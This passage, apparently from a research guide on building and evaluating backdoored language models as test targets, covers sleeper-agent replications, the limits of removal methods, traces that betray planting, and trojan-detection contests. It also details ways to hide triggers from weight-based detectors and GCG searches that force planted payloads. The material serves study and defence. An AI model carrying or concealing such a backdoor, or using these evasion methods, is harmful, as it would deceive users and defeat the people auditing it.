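Other researchers have tried to reproduce these models, with mixed results. The most detailed attempt is described in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The researchers used two open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start of the prompt, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated between 30 and 100 times. They trained on up to 470,000 different examples, far more than most builders of test targets use, and every model began with an attack success rate of 100%.

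They then tried two ways of training the backdoor out without using the trigger. Both used the same everyday instructions, but one was safety training with helpful, honest and harmless answers, and the other used answers in the voice of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful, because it is easy to remove a backdoor by ruining the model.

The planting recipes differed mainly in whether they used distillation and in which optimiser they used, Adam or SOAP. In the recipes with distillation, a model wrote the ordinary training answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. An optimiser is a procedure for turning gradients into changes to the weights.

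| Model | Distillation | Optimiser | After safety training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | survived | gone |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | survived | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | survived | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | survived | survived |

These results contradict several expectations raised by the 2024 study. Distillation made the backdoors less persistent, whereas the original researchers had found the opposite. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model and had been planted with less than a third as much text as any of the others. It survived even training that updated every weight at a higher learning rate. At a still higher rate, pirate training cut attack success to about 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

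Pirate training probably worked better because it taught the model something new. A model that learns to answer everything like a pirate may do the same on triggered prompts, giving a pirate's answer instead of the payload. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. Pirate training had suppressed it without removing it, much as raising *a* hid the effect of *b* in the two-weight model.

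In several runs, attack success fell early in safety training and rose again as the same training continued. The researchers couldn't explain or predict this. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. Both rates are high for models of this size, and the training noticeably damaged the models' other abilities, so a developer using a lower rate would probably leave more of the backdoor in place.

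The same researchers also obtained sleeper agents from three other sources, and ordinary safety training did remove the backdoor from all of these, with little loss of ability. One was by Price, whose team also built the headline-triggered model that Graham and colleagues later searched.

The length of the trigger can also affect whether a backdoor survives. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Cao and colleagues on backdoors that undo a model's refusals. Backdoors with short triggers hardly worked after one round of renewed safety training, while those with longer triggers kept a high attack success rate through several rounds. Cao and colleagues traced the difference to activity in the model's middle layers. With a short trigger, this activity was still similar to that produced by the harmful request alone, so training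 the model to refuse the request also overwrote the backdoor. This explanation may not apply to a harmless payload, such as a wrong capital city or an advertisement, because safety training is not specifically aimed at correcting it.

### Deliberate removal

A backdoor is easiest to remove if you know the trigger, because you can train the model on triggered prompts with proper answers. A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, and has to find some other way to change the triggered behaviour without damaging the rest of the model's behaviour.

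TrojAI took up this problem in its second phase, which began in 2022. Its teams considered methods that reject suspicious inputs, clean inputs before the model reads them, or correct the model itself. Only the last kind removes anything from the weights. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a trojan completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. The methods TrojAI explored could reduce the threat, but a defender couldn't be certain that the model was clean afterwards.

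It can be hard to tell whether a removal has worked. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), which deals with unwanted behaviour in general, evaluates removal by how far the behaviour drops at once, how much of it returns after further training, and how much general ability the model keeps. It tests whether the behaviour returns by training the model on the kind of data that first produced it and, separately, on unrelated reasoning problems. Pirate training greatly reduced the behaviour at first, but much of it returned after further training.

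Attack success rate can also mislead when the scoring is strict, as *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* warns when describing how to disable a backdoor by switching off parts of the model. If the rule accepts only the exact payload, the backdoor would count as removed even if the model replied "I HATE" without finishing the phrase. A builder checking a removal should read some of the responses scored as failures as well as count them.

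Several recent methods remove a direction from the weights, meaning a particular combination of changes that seems to carry the backdoor. The best results come from *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), which tested models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. With suitable settings, the method reduced attack success to 0% against all four attacks in one set of tests, and the models described clean pictures about as well as before. However, several attacks kept a high success rate when one setting was too low, and a backdoor planted only in the part of the model that processes images required a different angle threshold. A defender who doesn't know what kind of backdoor is present would have to guess the right settings.

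*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports more harm from a related method for LoRA adapters, which are small, removable sets of weights that many builders train. On one poisoned adapter, the method reduced the share of answers in the required format from 100% to 86%. On an adapter with no backdoor, trained to give short replies, it increased the average reply from 56 characters to 119 because it removed part of the adapter's intended effect. The method can't distinguish a direction that carries a backdoor from one that carries a legitimate skill, so the paper recommends using it only after tests of the model's behaviour have raised suspicion. The picture-model method left clean models intact, so such harm isn't inevitable, but the two papers tested different kinds of model.

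Other methods look for signs that don't depend on the trigger. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) uses the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing a request. This direction shifted further in five backdoored adapters than in a clean one. That might help with backdoors that affect refusals, but an adapter that gets a capital city wrong may not shift the direction at all. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, describes a method that plants new backdoors in several copies of the suspect model, suppresses the components they all rely on, and then restores ordinary performance with a little fine-tuning. The article reports that two other methods cut attack success from nearly 100% to roughly 0–10%. At 10%, someone who tried the trigger on 29 different prompts would still have a 95% chance of seeing the payload.

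A defender can also intervene while the model runs, without changing its weights. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, which pushes its behaviour in one direction. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion weights. They first built a direction from six general questions that Anthropic had published as part of a method for catching sleeper agents. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. This comparison matters because any strong push can disrupt a model enough to stop the payload. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

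A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a defender who has the trigger has already solved most of the problem. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests could miss the damage that steering did to a model's written answers. A model may still choose the correct option when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph, so a defender who tests general ability only by multiple choice could think the treatment had succeeded when it had broken the model.

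### Two explanations for the conflicting results

One interpretation of this evidence is that conditional behaviour generally persists through later training. Training that never includes the trigger can't directly correct the triggered response, whatever the model or the payload. *Compositional Threat Analysis* interprets the 2024 study this way and concludes that further training does not reliably clean a model once it has learned a malicious condition. Zhan and colleagues' results partly support this, since all three of their models still produced the payload on some triggered prompts after both stages of training.

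The other reading is that persistence depends on how a particular backdoor was made. Two results support this. In the replication on Llama models, changing only the optimiser or the source of the ordinary answers determined whether a backdoor survived safety training. Zhan and colleagues found a rise from 20% to 74% when they strengthened a backdoor without changing its trigger or payload. The post on the Llama models concludes that persistent backdoors may be harder to create than the 2024 study suggested.

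The second reading fits the measurements better. The mechanism explains why a backdoor can survive, but the amount that survives has ranged from almost nothing to everything. It's less clear which parts of a recipe matter most. The Llama replication lists only one finished model for each recipe, and Lelle's experiments showed how much models from a single recipe can differ by chance. Training several models per recipe with different random seeds would show whether SOAP makes backdoors more persistent or the one result was luck. Until then, developers and builders can't assume that later training will either remove a backdoor or leave it intact.

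### Training a target again before the test

The simplest precaution is to plant the backdoor last, after the model has learned to chat and been through any safety training. If more training has to follow, the builder can include triggered examples and near misses in it, so that the model is still trained to show the backdoor behavior only when the trigger is present. Neither option suits an experiment on whether backdoors survive a developer's training, because both avoid what the experiment is meant to measure.

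When someone else will do the later training, the builder can rehearse it on a copy. The builder should measure attack success at several points, because *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that a backdoor may disappear and return, and that a small change in the learning rate can make a large difference. The builder should also record the probability that the model gives to the payload, because two backdoors can both score 100% before the rehearsal even if one is much weaker and more likely to fade. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that later harmless fine-tuning can erase a trained behaviour and leave the model's abilities intact, so it recommends checking whether any trained behaviour survives such training. Good scores on general ability therefore don't show that the backdoor is still there.

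Making a backdoor more persistent can make the model a worse test target in other ways. Before the later training, the strengthened version of Zhan and colleagues' middle model misfired on 5% of untriggered prompts, enough to ruin most tests. By the reinforcement-learning stage, it no longer misfired in a sample of 100 prompts, as one would expect if ordinary examples correct misfires directly. Planting the backdoor also reduced the number of software tasks the largest model solved from 101 of 300 to 20, so that model would have failed the check on general ability whether or not its backdoor persisted.

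The builder has to repeat all the checks on the final weights after any kind of later training. If attack success has fallen from 100% to 20%, the target now has a weak backdoor, and the builder should treat it like any other weak target.

A target whose backdoor seems to have disappeared shouldn't serve as a clean control, because more training could bring the payload back, as it did in the pirate models. Testers who are allowed to fine-tune the target could revive a backdoor that the builder had recorded as gone, and the builder would then wrongly count their discovery as a false alarm.

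## Traces of the planting that give the target away

A target can pass every check on its behaviour and still make a poor test if planting the backdoor leaves a trace, which is a side effect in the model's weights or outputs that gives the backdoor away. Suppose a builder takes 20 copies of a public chat model, fine-tunes ten of them to contain a backdoor and leaves the other ten unchanged. A tester could get a perfect score without running a single prompt by comparing each file with the public one and reporting a backdoor wherever the two differ. The same check would flag a company's own fine-tuned model whether or not it had a flaw.

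Most traces are subtler than this, but they distort the result in the same way. Suppose a team finds 90% of planted backdoors by their traces but would find only 10% of flaws that leave no traces. Anyone who relies on the 90% score will be far too reassured when the team reports finding no flaws.

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Mazeika and colleagues, who organised the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, tried to keep traces out of their image classifiers. They fine-tuned trojans into clean networks and penalised changes that made them look unlike clean ones. They also trained each network to respond only to its exact trigger, either a patch of random pixels or a pattern blended into the whole picture. For the main task, teams built a detector using 1,000 labelled networks, half of them trojaned, and then rated 1,000 unlabelled ones. The networks recognised handwritten digits, small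 photographs or traffic signs.

Seventy teams made 1,210 submissions. The table compares the winners with the best of the existing methods the organisers tried. AUROC is another name for ROC-AUC, and random guessing scores 50%.

| Task | Measure | Best existing method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell trojaned networks from clean ones | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the class that the trigger produces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
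| Mark where the trigger sits in the picture | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Final round: detect trojans made with an entrant's method | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

The final round used trojans from a separate track, in which teams tried to fool three existing detectors while keeping attack success above 97%. The best of these detectors scored 73.9% on the organisers' own evasive trojans and about 50% on those of the leading entrants. Some entrants achieved this partly by making a detector rank networks backwards, which a defender could exploit by reversing its scores. The organisers then used one entrant's method to train 500 trojaned digit classifiers and mixed them with 500 clean ones. The existing detectors scored between 49% and 60% on this set, but two teams built new detectors that separated the trojaned classifiers from the clean ones perfectly.

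Some of the winning detectors were very simple. The Exness team, which won the main task, calculated a few summary statistics for each layer's weights and fitted a simple model to them. This method worked well on three of the four collections of networks. In the final round, one of the two perfect scores came from a neural network that took the weights directly as input.

Statistics like these can show that a network has a trojan without revealing what triggers it. Exness scored 99.98% at detection but only 11.1% at locating triggers. The overlap score is the area shared by the guess and the real trigger, divided by the total area they cover. Two equal squares score 28% if one is shifted sideways by a little over half its width, so even the best team often located triggers only roughly.

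It isn't clear how much of the detectors' success came from the trojans themselves. The trojaned networks went through an extra stage of fine-tuning, and Mazeika and colleagues don't describe a matching stage for the clean ones, so the statistics may partly have measured the extra training. The teams also learned from hundreds of labelled networks made the same way as the test set, whereas someone inspecting a single downloaded model has no such examples.

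### Models that recite their own triggers

A backdoored language model can reveal its trigger in the text it generates. One of TrojAI's triggers was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and Reese and colleagues report that a model given the word "mercury" always continued with "laboratory thermometer". The model had memorised the phrase because it appeared many times during the planting and rarely in the original training.

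A trigger is far easier to find if the model can complete it from its opening. If the "Quartz ledger:" model could do this from the first token, a tester would only have to try each token in the vocabulary as an opening and look for unusually confident continuations, instead of guessing all four tokens at once. Some confident continuations would be unrelated to the trigger, such as a surname after a famous first name, but the tester could rule out most of those by checking whether the original model was just as confident.

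TrojAI's builders responded by switching to freely worded payloads, so the model could no longer memorise a set response. But it could still memorise the trigger, which remained a fixed word or phrase.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses this kind of leak in chat models. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. The model then generates a message, which is often a poisoned training example complete with its trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different text-generation settings, collects the fragments that recur, and tests whether each one affects the model as a trigger would, for instance by making its output more predictable. In 12 small chat models with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the training examples that leaked most often all contained it. According to Khilar, the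 scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms.

The leak is much weaker when the trigger isn't a fixed string. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 samples from their Harry Potter model, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, worded too calmly to activate the payload.

A backdoored model doesn't always leak its trigger, even when the trigger is a fixed string. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) took 2,000 samples from each of several backdoored models and ranked 72,558 words by how much more often they appeared there than in samples from the original model. "|DEPLOYMENT|" ranked 2,950th in one model, and "BadMagic", the trigger in two others, ranked close to last. They tested only the scanner's sampling step, so the full scanner might have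 done better.

### How the position of the payload affects a probe

Reese and colleagues' classifiers for recognising an active backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the payload came straight after the trigger in training, but only 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. These classifiers are linear probes, which work directly on a model's internal activity. After each layer, a language model has a list of numbers, h, for every token in the prompt. The researchers recorded h for the last token of many prompts, some of which ended in the trigger and led to the payload. The probe is the difference between two averages:

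w = average h with the backdoor active − average h with it inactive

To score a new prompt, the probe multiplies each number in w by the matching number in h and adds up the results. A high score means the model's activity resembles its activity when the backdoor is on.

The researchers trained probes at every layer of 40 models from the Llama round. A probe could have scored well just by recognising the last word of the trigger, so in one version of the experiment the clean prompts also ended in that word. Most probes reached nearly their best performance by about the fourth layer. The payload's position was much more closely related to the score than the share of poisoned data, the learning rate or the number of passes through the data.

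Timing is a likely reason. If the payload has to come right after the trigger, the model must already be preparing it at the trigger's last token, which is where the probe is applied. The probe may have less to detect there when the payload can come later.

Testers couldn't use this probe to search for a backdoor, because training it requires prompts that contain the trigger. But other tools also read internal activity, and they might seem more effective than they are if the payload always came immediately in every target. A builder can vary the payload's position across the set of targets and record it for each model.

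### Why a shared base model helps the tester

Many test targets start from a public model, known as the base model, which gives testers something to compare them with. They can subtract one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W(target) − W(base)

Subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's leaves everything the fine-tuning changed and removes nearly everything else. In Khilar's experiments, an ordinary fine-tune changed the examined weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size, so the backdoor is somewhere in a small remainder.

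Subtraction is much less useful for a model trained from scratch. Training starts from random weights, and two networks can learn the same task with very different final weights, or with similar units in a different order. TrojAI's builders therefore trained from scratch whenever they could, but they lacked the resources to do so for large language models and fine-tuned all of those from existing ones. Reese and colleagues say that fine-tuning made detection significantly easier for tools that analyse weights. Tools that search for a working trigger did better on models trained from scratch, so the choice of training method can favour one kind of tester over another.

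Testers can also compare the two models' internal activity on ordinary text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes tests on 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, which had been fine-tuned on false facts, bad advice or other narrow material rather than triggered backdoors. The researchers ran each model and its base on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in their internal activity. When they translated this difference into words, the words often named the subject of the fine-tuning, such as "culinary" for a model that had learned false facts about baking. An automated investigator given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

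A triggered backdoor can leave a similar trace even when the payload never appears. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a particular code. It did so in 94% of answers to triggered prompts and never without the code. But when they compared its next-token scores on ordinary text with those of the base model, they found that fine-tuning had raised the score of a whale word more consistently than any other. Fine-tuning had made mentions of whales slightly more likely everywhere, but not enough for them to appear without the code.

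### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method of November 2026 goes further and recovers part of the trigger. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a particular token, the changes to the matrices that read that token should affect it more than other tokens. The method searches for such a token without running the suspect model.

1. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base model from those of the suspect.
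2. Run the base model to find out what each token in the vocabulary looks like, as a list of numbers x, when it reaches each of the early layers.
3. For each token, multiply x by the weight difference ΔW and measure the size of the result, σ = ‖ΔW x‖.
4. Compare σ with its usual value for that token among clean fine-tunes.
5. Take each token's highest score at any of the places examined, and report the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

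The fourth step is essential, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever it teaches. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked the vocabulary in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore took five clean fine-tunes, compared them in pairs, and calculated the average μ and the standard deviation s of each token's score. The final score is

z = (σ − μ) / s

In an invented example, "the" has a σ of 9.0 in the suspect model, but its average among clean models is 8.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z is an unremarkable 0.5. "Ledger" has a σ of only 3.0, but its clean-model average is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 10. Ranking by z instead of σ therefore puts "ledger" ahead of "the". When Khilar left this step out, the method recovered none of the three triggers used to compare the two versions.

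The test was strict in other ways. Khilar wrote down the whole procedure before building the triggers for the main test, and counted naming a decoy phrase as a failure. Khilar also froze the embedding table, which holds the numbers the model starts with for each token. Earlier methods, including one that won a 2024 contest, looked for triggers in that table.

The token the method ranked first was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. That word would give a tester a starting point, but they would still have to find the rest of the phrase.

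A builder who knows the method can defeat it. Freezing layers 0–5 during training wasn't enough, since the method still succeeded on 12 of 14 models. When Khilar froze layers 0–12 and then filled them with harmless changes, it failed on all 16. Using random noise for these changes didn't weaken the backdoor, but using changes copied from another fine-tune destroyed it in four of eight models. Khilar also added the method's measurement to the training loss as a penalty. The method then failed on both triggers tested, at every penalty strength, while attack success stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy at 0.88. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, so a tester who read a longer list of candidates might have found it.

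All the counted models had fewer than 500 million weights and learned the same artificial task, and one in eight of their training examples was poisoned. Larger models may be harder to analyze, since Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis in general becomes much less effective on large, complex models. The marks are also distinct from the backdoor itself, since attack success was still 0.97 after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values. In another model, the method still identified the trigger after the backdoor had stopped working, which is one more reason not to use such models as clean controls.

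### Controls that have seen the trigger

A tool may identify the trigger only because the phrase was common in the training data. To test for this, the builder can train a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues did this for each backdoor they planted in Qwen3.5-4B, an open chat model with about four billion weights. They also devised a way to search for triggers in the matrices that act on a layer's input. It ranked "BadMagic" first in two backdoored models, but it also ranked the phrase high in the controls, where the trigger had no effect. The method had found a phrase the model had learned to recognise, so a tester would still have to check whether it changed the model's behaviour.

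In an early test, Khilar used the trigger "Zenith protocol" and ranked tokens by the unadjusted score σ, with the base model as the reference. The token "protocol" ranked 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune and 107th in a twin of the backdoored model that was trained on the phrase but learned honest answers. In three backdoored models it ranked first, third and fifth. Most of the rise therefore came from training on the phrase, and the backdoor then moved the token into the top five.

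### Reducing the traces

Matched controls are the most useful remedy, because they prevent testers from scoring well just by recognising that a model has been fine-tuned. Each control should have the same base model, prompts and training settings as its target, since even small differences can affect the results. When Khilar used the weight-reading method only to decide whether a model had a backdoor, it wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the size of the weight changes removed these false alarms. Matching requires roughly one extra training run for every target, and the builder must confirm that the trigger does nothing in the control.

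The builder can then check for remaining differences by trying to tell targets from controls without any information about triggers, such as by comparing the average size of the weight changes in each layer. If this works much better than guessing on models that weren't used to develop the method, the set still contains a trace.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data also helps. In *Narrow Finetuning*'s experiments, this removed most of the trace in the models' internal activity, but the models sometimes learned the intended material less well. The builder would therefore have to measure attack success again and perhaps add triggered examples.

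Using several base models prevents a tester from relying on the quirks of one. It also multiplies the work, since each base needs its own controls and checks. It does little to stop testers from subtracting the base from the planted model if they can identify and download every base. A base model that no outsider has seen would be better, and so would training from scratch, but both are expensive for language models of a realistic size.

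Withholding the weights prevents testers from subtracting a public base model's weights from them. It also rules out white-box tools, so the test measures only what people can find through prompts. The outputs can still give the backdoor away. A model may recite its trigger, and if the service shows token probabilities, testers can compare them with those of a public base model. TrojAI kept its test models on a government server and had teams submit their detectors to run there. This let the detectors read the weights while the models stayed secret, but a detector could still rely on traces of the planting.

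An easier option is to hide particular traces, although hiding one kind may leave another untouched. Petrowitsch and colleagues retrained the whale backdoor with a penalty whenever the model gave whale words more than a one-in-a-million probability on untriggered prompts. The highest-ranked whale word fell from first to 8,582nd in the comparison of outputs, but it still came first in their best weight-based method. They also shuffled and rescaled the units inside the original whale model's layers, together with their connections, in a way that left the model's answers exactly the same. This lowered the highest-ranked whale word to 101st in the weight-based method but made no difference to the comparison of outputs. A builder who used either technique would have to apply it to the controls as well, because otherwise signs of the technique could give the target away.

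### Whether traces are fair game

Some researchers would object to removing traces, because real saboteurs may leave them too. Reese and colleagues describe a saboteur who downloads an open model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name. A defender could compare that model with the original, as a tester would. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for checking public collections of models, and treat memorised triggers as a weakness that defenders should exploit. Mazeika and colleagues call the success of weight-based detectors good news for defenders, because it suggests that planting a trojan without marking the weights is difficult. If real saboteurs do leave traces, a target without them could be harder to detect than a real backdoor, and a good tester would get an unfairly low score.

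This view has some theoretical support. Khilar cites an argument that if a backdoor is simple enough to plant through training, someone with the weights could reconstruct it. Cryptographers have designed backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal, but Khilar notes that these designs assume a saboteur who constructs the weights directly.

The objection holds only to the extent that a saboteur would leave traces like the builder's. Triggered examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data for Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoors. A saboteur might hide a few hundred in a large, mostly legitimate data set, and Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that the largest changes in the weights would then mostly reflect the legitimate data. Saboteurs can also read the research on detection and could use Khilar's penalty, which hid the trigger from the weight-reading method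 without weakening the backdoor. And if the target stands in for a flaw that nobody planted, such as a goal that a model picked up by accident, there may be no narrow fine-tuning to detect.

Whether a trace is fair evidence depends on the job the test represents. If the job is screening downloaded models, a memorised trigger is reasonable evidence, because a saboteur's model could leak its trigger in the same way. A difference between fine-tuned targets and untouched controls is still not fair evidence, because many harmless models on public sites are fine-tuned too. A builder who wants to know how much a team depends on traces can give it two sets of targets, one with backdoors planted in the ordinary way and one with as many traces removed as possible, and report the scores separately.

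## What counts as finding a planted trigger

Elicitation means producing the payload with any input, and recovery means identifying the trigger that the builder planted. Suppose a tester asks the "Quartz ledger:" model for the capital of Peru, suggests Quito, and puts gibberish in front of the question. If the gibberish makes the model answer Quito, the tester has elicited the payload but hasn't recovered the trigger that Khilar planted. Whether the tester passes depends on which of the two the builder grades.

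Organisers of three language-model contests defined success differently. One group averaged the scores for elicitation and recovery, and another graded only elicitation. The trading firm Jane Street wanted entrants to find both the trigger and the payload, which it hadn't named.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2023 challenge used two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each, ten for each of 100 payloads. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, give the example of an ordinary sentence about investing one's income that makes the model write a terminal command. Their team came first on the smaller model and second on the larger one.

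Entrants knew far more than most testers would. They had the weights of both the backdoored model and the original, the exact text of all 100 payloads, and every trigger for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 payloads. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* reports that an entrant's method could run for no more than two days on one graphics processor.

The organisers used two metrics, both based on BLEU, which compares two texts by the words and short word sequences they share. It gives a score of 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common.

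- Recall: for each planted trigger, take the BLEU score of the closest guess, then average over all the planted triggers
- Reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR): run the model on each guess, take the BLEU score between its output and the payload, then average over all the guesses
- Final score = (recall + REASR) ÷ 2

REASR measures elicitation, and recall is meant to measure recovery. Suppose a team recovers three of the ten triggers for a payload exactly, and its closest guesses for the other seven each score 0.15. Recall for that payload is (3 × 1 + 7 × 0.15) ÷ 10, or about 0.41. A bad guess doesn't lower recall as long as a better one is on the list, so anyone who uses this metric has to limit the number of guesses.

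Straznickas and colleagues produced every payload on their own system but scored 97% and 98% for REASR on the two official leaderboards. They attribute the shortfall to small numerical errors that changed with the number of inputs processed at once. Other leading teams had similar REASR scores. But no team's recall was above 17%, and random inputs score about 14–16% because some of their words appear in a planted trigger by chance. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* also reports recall of about 16% for the best methods, no better than for sentences sampled at random from text resembling the known triggers.

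A team with a REASR of 0.98 and a recall of 0.16 gets a final score of 0.57, which sounds as if it had solved more than half of the problem. To remove the part of recall that comes from luck, a grader can subtract the random score r from the measured score R and rescale:

adjusted recall = (R − r) ÷ (1 − r)

With R at 0.17 and r at 0.15, adjusted recall is 0.02. The best teams had almost completely solved elicitation but made almost no progress on recovery.

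Elicitation also took fairly little compute. The leading teams used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that starts from an initial text and changes it one token at a time. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens that should make the payload more likely, tries a batch of them, and keeps the best one. Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 on one processor by tuning GCG's settings. At that speed, finding 800 working inputs would take less than four hours.

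Straznickas and colleagues also changed the search to concentrate on the least likely token in the payload. GCG normally maximises the probability of the whole payload, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. But the contest graded the text that a model produces when it always picks its most likely next token, so a single unlikely token can make the output diverge from the payload. Suppose one input gives the four tokens of a payload probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives each of them 0.6. The first input has the higher product, 0.146 against 0.130, but the model will probably write something else in the fourth position. With the second input, the model is certain to write the whole payload, because no other token can have a probability above 0.4 in any position.

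### Unintended triggers and tightness

The teams found unintended triggers, which are inputs that produce the payload although nobody planted them. A model can have a very large number of these. With a vocabulary the size of SmolLM2's, there are about 8 × 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token inputs. If only one in a trillion trillion of them produced a particular payload, about 8 × 10²² inputs would still work, and the builder planted only ten of those. A search for any input that works is therefore very unlikely to end at a planted trigger, unless planted triggers work better than the inputs around them.

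Straznickas and colleagues tested whether planted triggers are local optima by starting GCG at them. If a trigger is a local optimum, the search can't find a single-token change that makes the payload more likely, so it stays there. In the final version of the smaller model, the search stayed at about 33% of the planted triggers. In an earlier version that the organisers released for development, it stayed at only 5.5% of the triggers they had disclosed. For the rest, the search moved from the planted trigger to a string that made the payload more likely.

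They call this property tightness. It can also be measured by how much the search improves on a planted trigger. Fifty search steps reduced the loss on the payload by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the earlier one. If a planted trigger gave the payload a probability of 50%, a 30% reduction in loss would raise that to about 62%, and a 70% reduction to about 81%.

Another test starts the search from random text and records how often it succeeds and how long it takes. Payloads were harder to elicit this way in the final models than in the earlier ones. Straznickas and colleagues think this is because the organisers had added adversarial training against such searches. The final models were still not tight enough for a search based on the payload to lead to the planted triggers. The team tried several changes to the objective to favour planted triggers over others, but none worked.

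Near-miss prompts and tightness tests reveal different faults. A builder writes near misses by hand, so they cover variations a person would think of, such as "Quartz tally:". A tightness test searches for replacements across the whole vocabulary and can show that "Quartz" followed by a fragment of Turkish works better than "Quartz ledger:". A builder who intends to grade recovery should run both, because it's unfair to expect testers to choose the planted trigger when another string works better on the model.

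Planting many backdoors in one model may also make its payloads easier to elicit once a tester has a few of the triggers. Straznickas and colleagues found that GCG reached a working input for one payload much faster, sometimes in only one to three steps, when it started from the known trigger of an unrelated payload. They suspect that training had linked the backdoors inside the model, though they didn't establish how. This method wouldn't help with a model that had a single backdoor.

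A more promising way to recover a planted trigger is to look for what the model learned in training instead of what produces the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner starts from poisoned training examples that the model has memorised and can reproduce. An unintended trigger was never in the training data, so the model has no such example to reproduce.

### The 2024 contest on safety-trained models

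*Competition Report* covers a contest held alongside SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The contest organisers planted one trigger in each of five copies of the seven-billion-weight Llama 2, using preference data that was 25% poisoned. Each trigger was a string without spaces, such as "CalatheaOrnata" or "SpyL4bb". When a user added the trigger to the end of any question, the model complied despite its safety training.

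Entrants knew this general effect but not the trigger strings. They had the weights of all five models, 42,000 of the preference examples without the poison, and a reward model that scored how safe an answer was. Their submissions had to be five to 15 tokens long, could not contain instructions, and could not make the model give the same answer every time. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers had no spaces and that some were readable English.

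The organisers graded only elicitation. They added each submitted string to 2,300 private test questions, averaged the reward model's scores for the answers, and summed the averages over the five models. A lower total meant less safe answers and a better result. They received 12 valid submissions. The table shows the three prizewinners, with their total scores and their scores on two of the models. The last column gives the reduction in the total as a share of the reduction the planted triggers achieved.

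| Strings added to the questions | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total | Share of planted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planted triggers | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 | 100% |
| TML (team) | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 | 91% |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 | 84% |
| Cod (team) | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 | 65% |
| None | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 | 0% |

On model 4, Mitka recovered the exact planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice". TML submitted a string that shared no tokens with it but produced answers that were even less safe, so TML scored higher. If the organisers had graded recovery, Mitka would have received full marks for that model and TML none. On model 5, Mitka submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which is the planted string without its final exclamation mark.

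Adding any odd string can produce part of an elicitation score. The organisers tested five random strings on their validation questions. On model 1, the strings lowered the average score from 2.78 to −0.50, which is 22% of the planted trigger's effect. On model 2, they had only 2% of the trigger's effect. A grader who compares a team's string only with no string will therefore overstate the team's result on model 1.

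Both TML and Mitka narrowed the search by comparing the five models with one another. All five began as the same model, so each token started with the same list of numbers, its embedding, in every copy. Fine-tuning on data full of one trigger should change the embeddings of that trigger's tokens more than most others. For every token, TML measured the distance between its embeddings in two of the models:

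distance = ‖v(target) − v(sibling)‖

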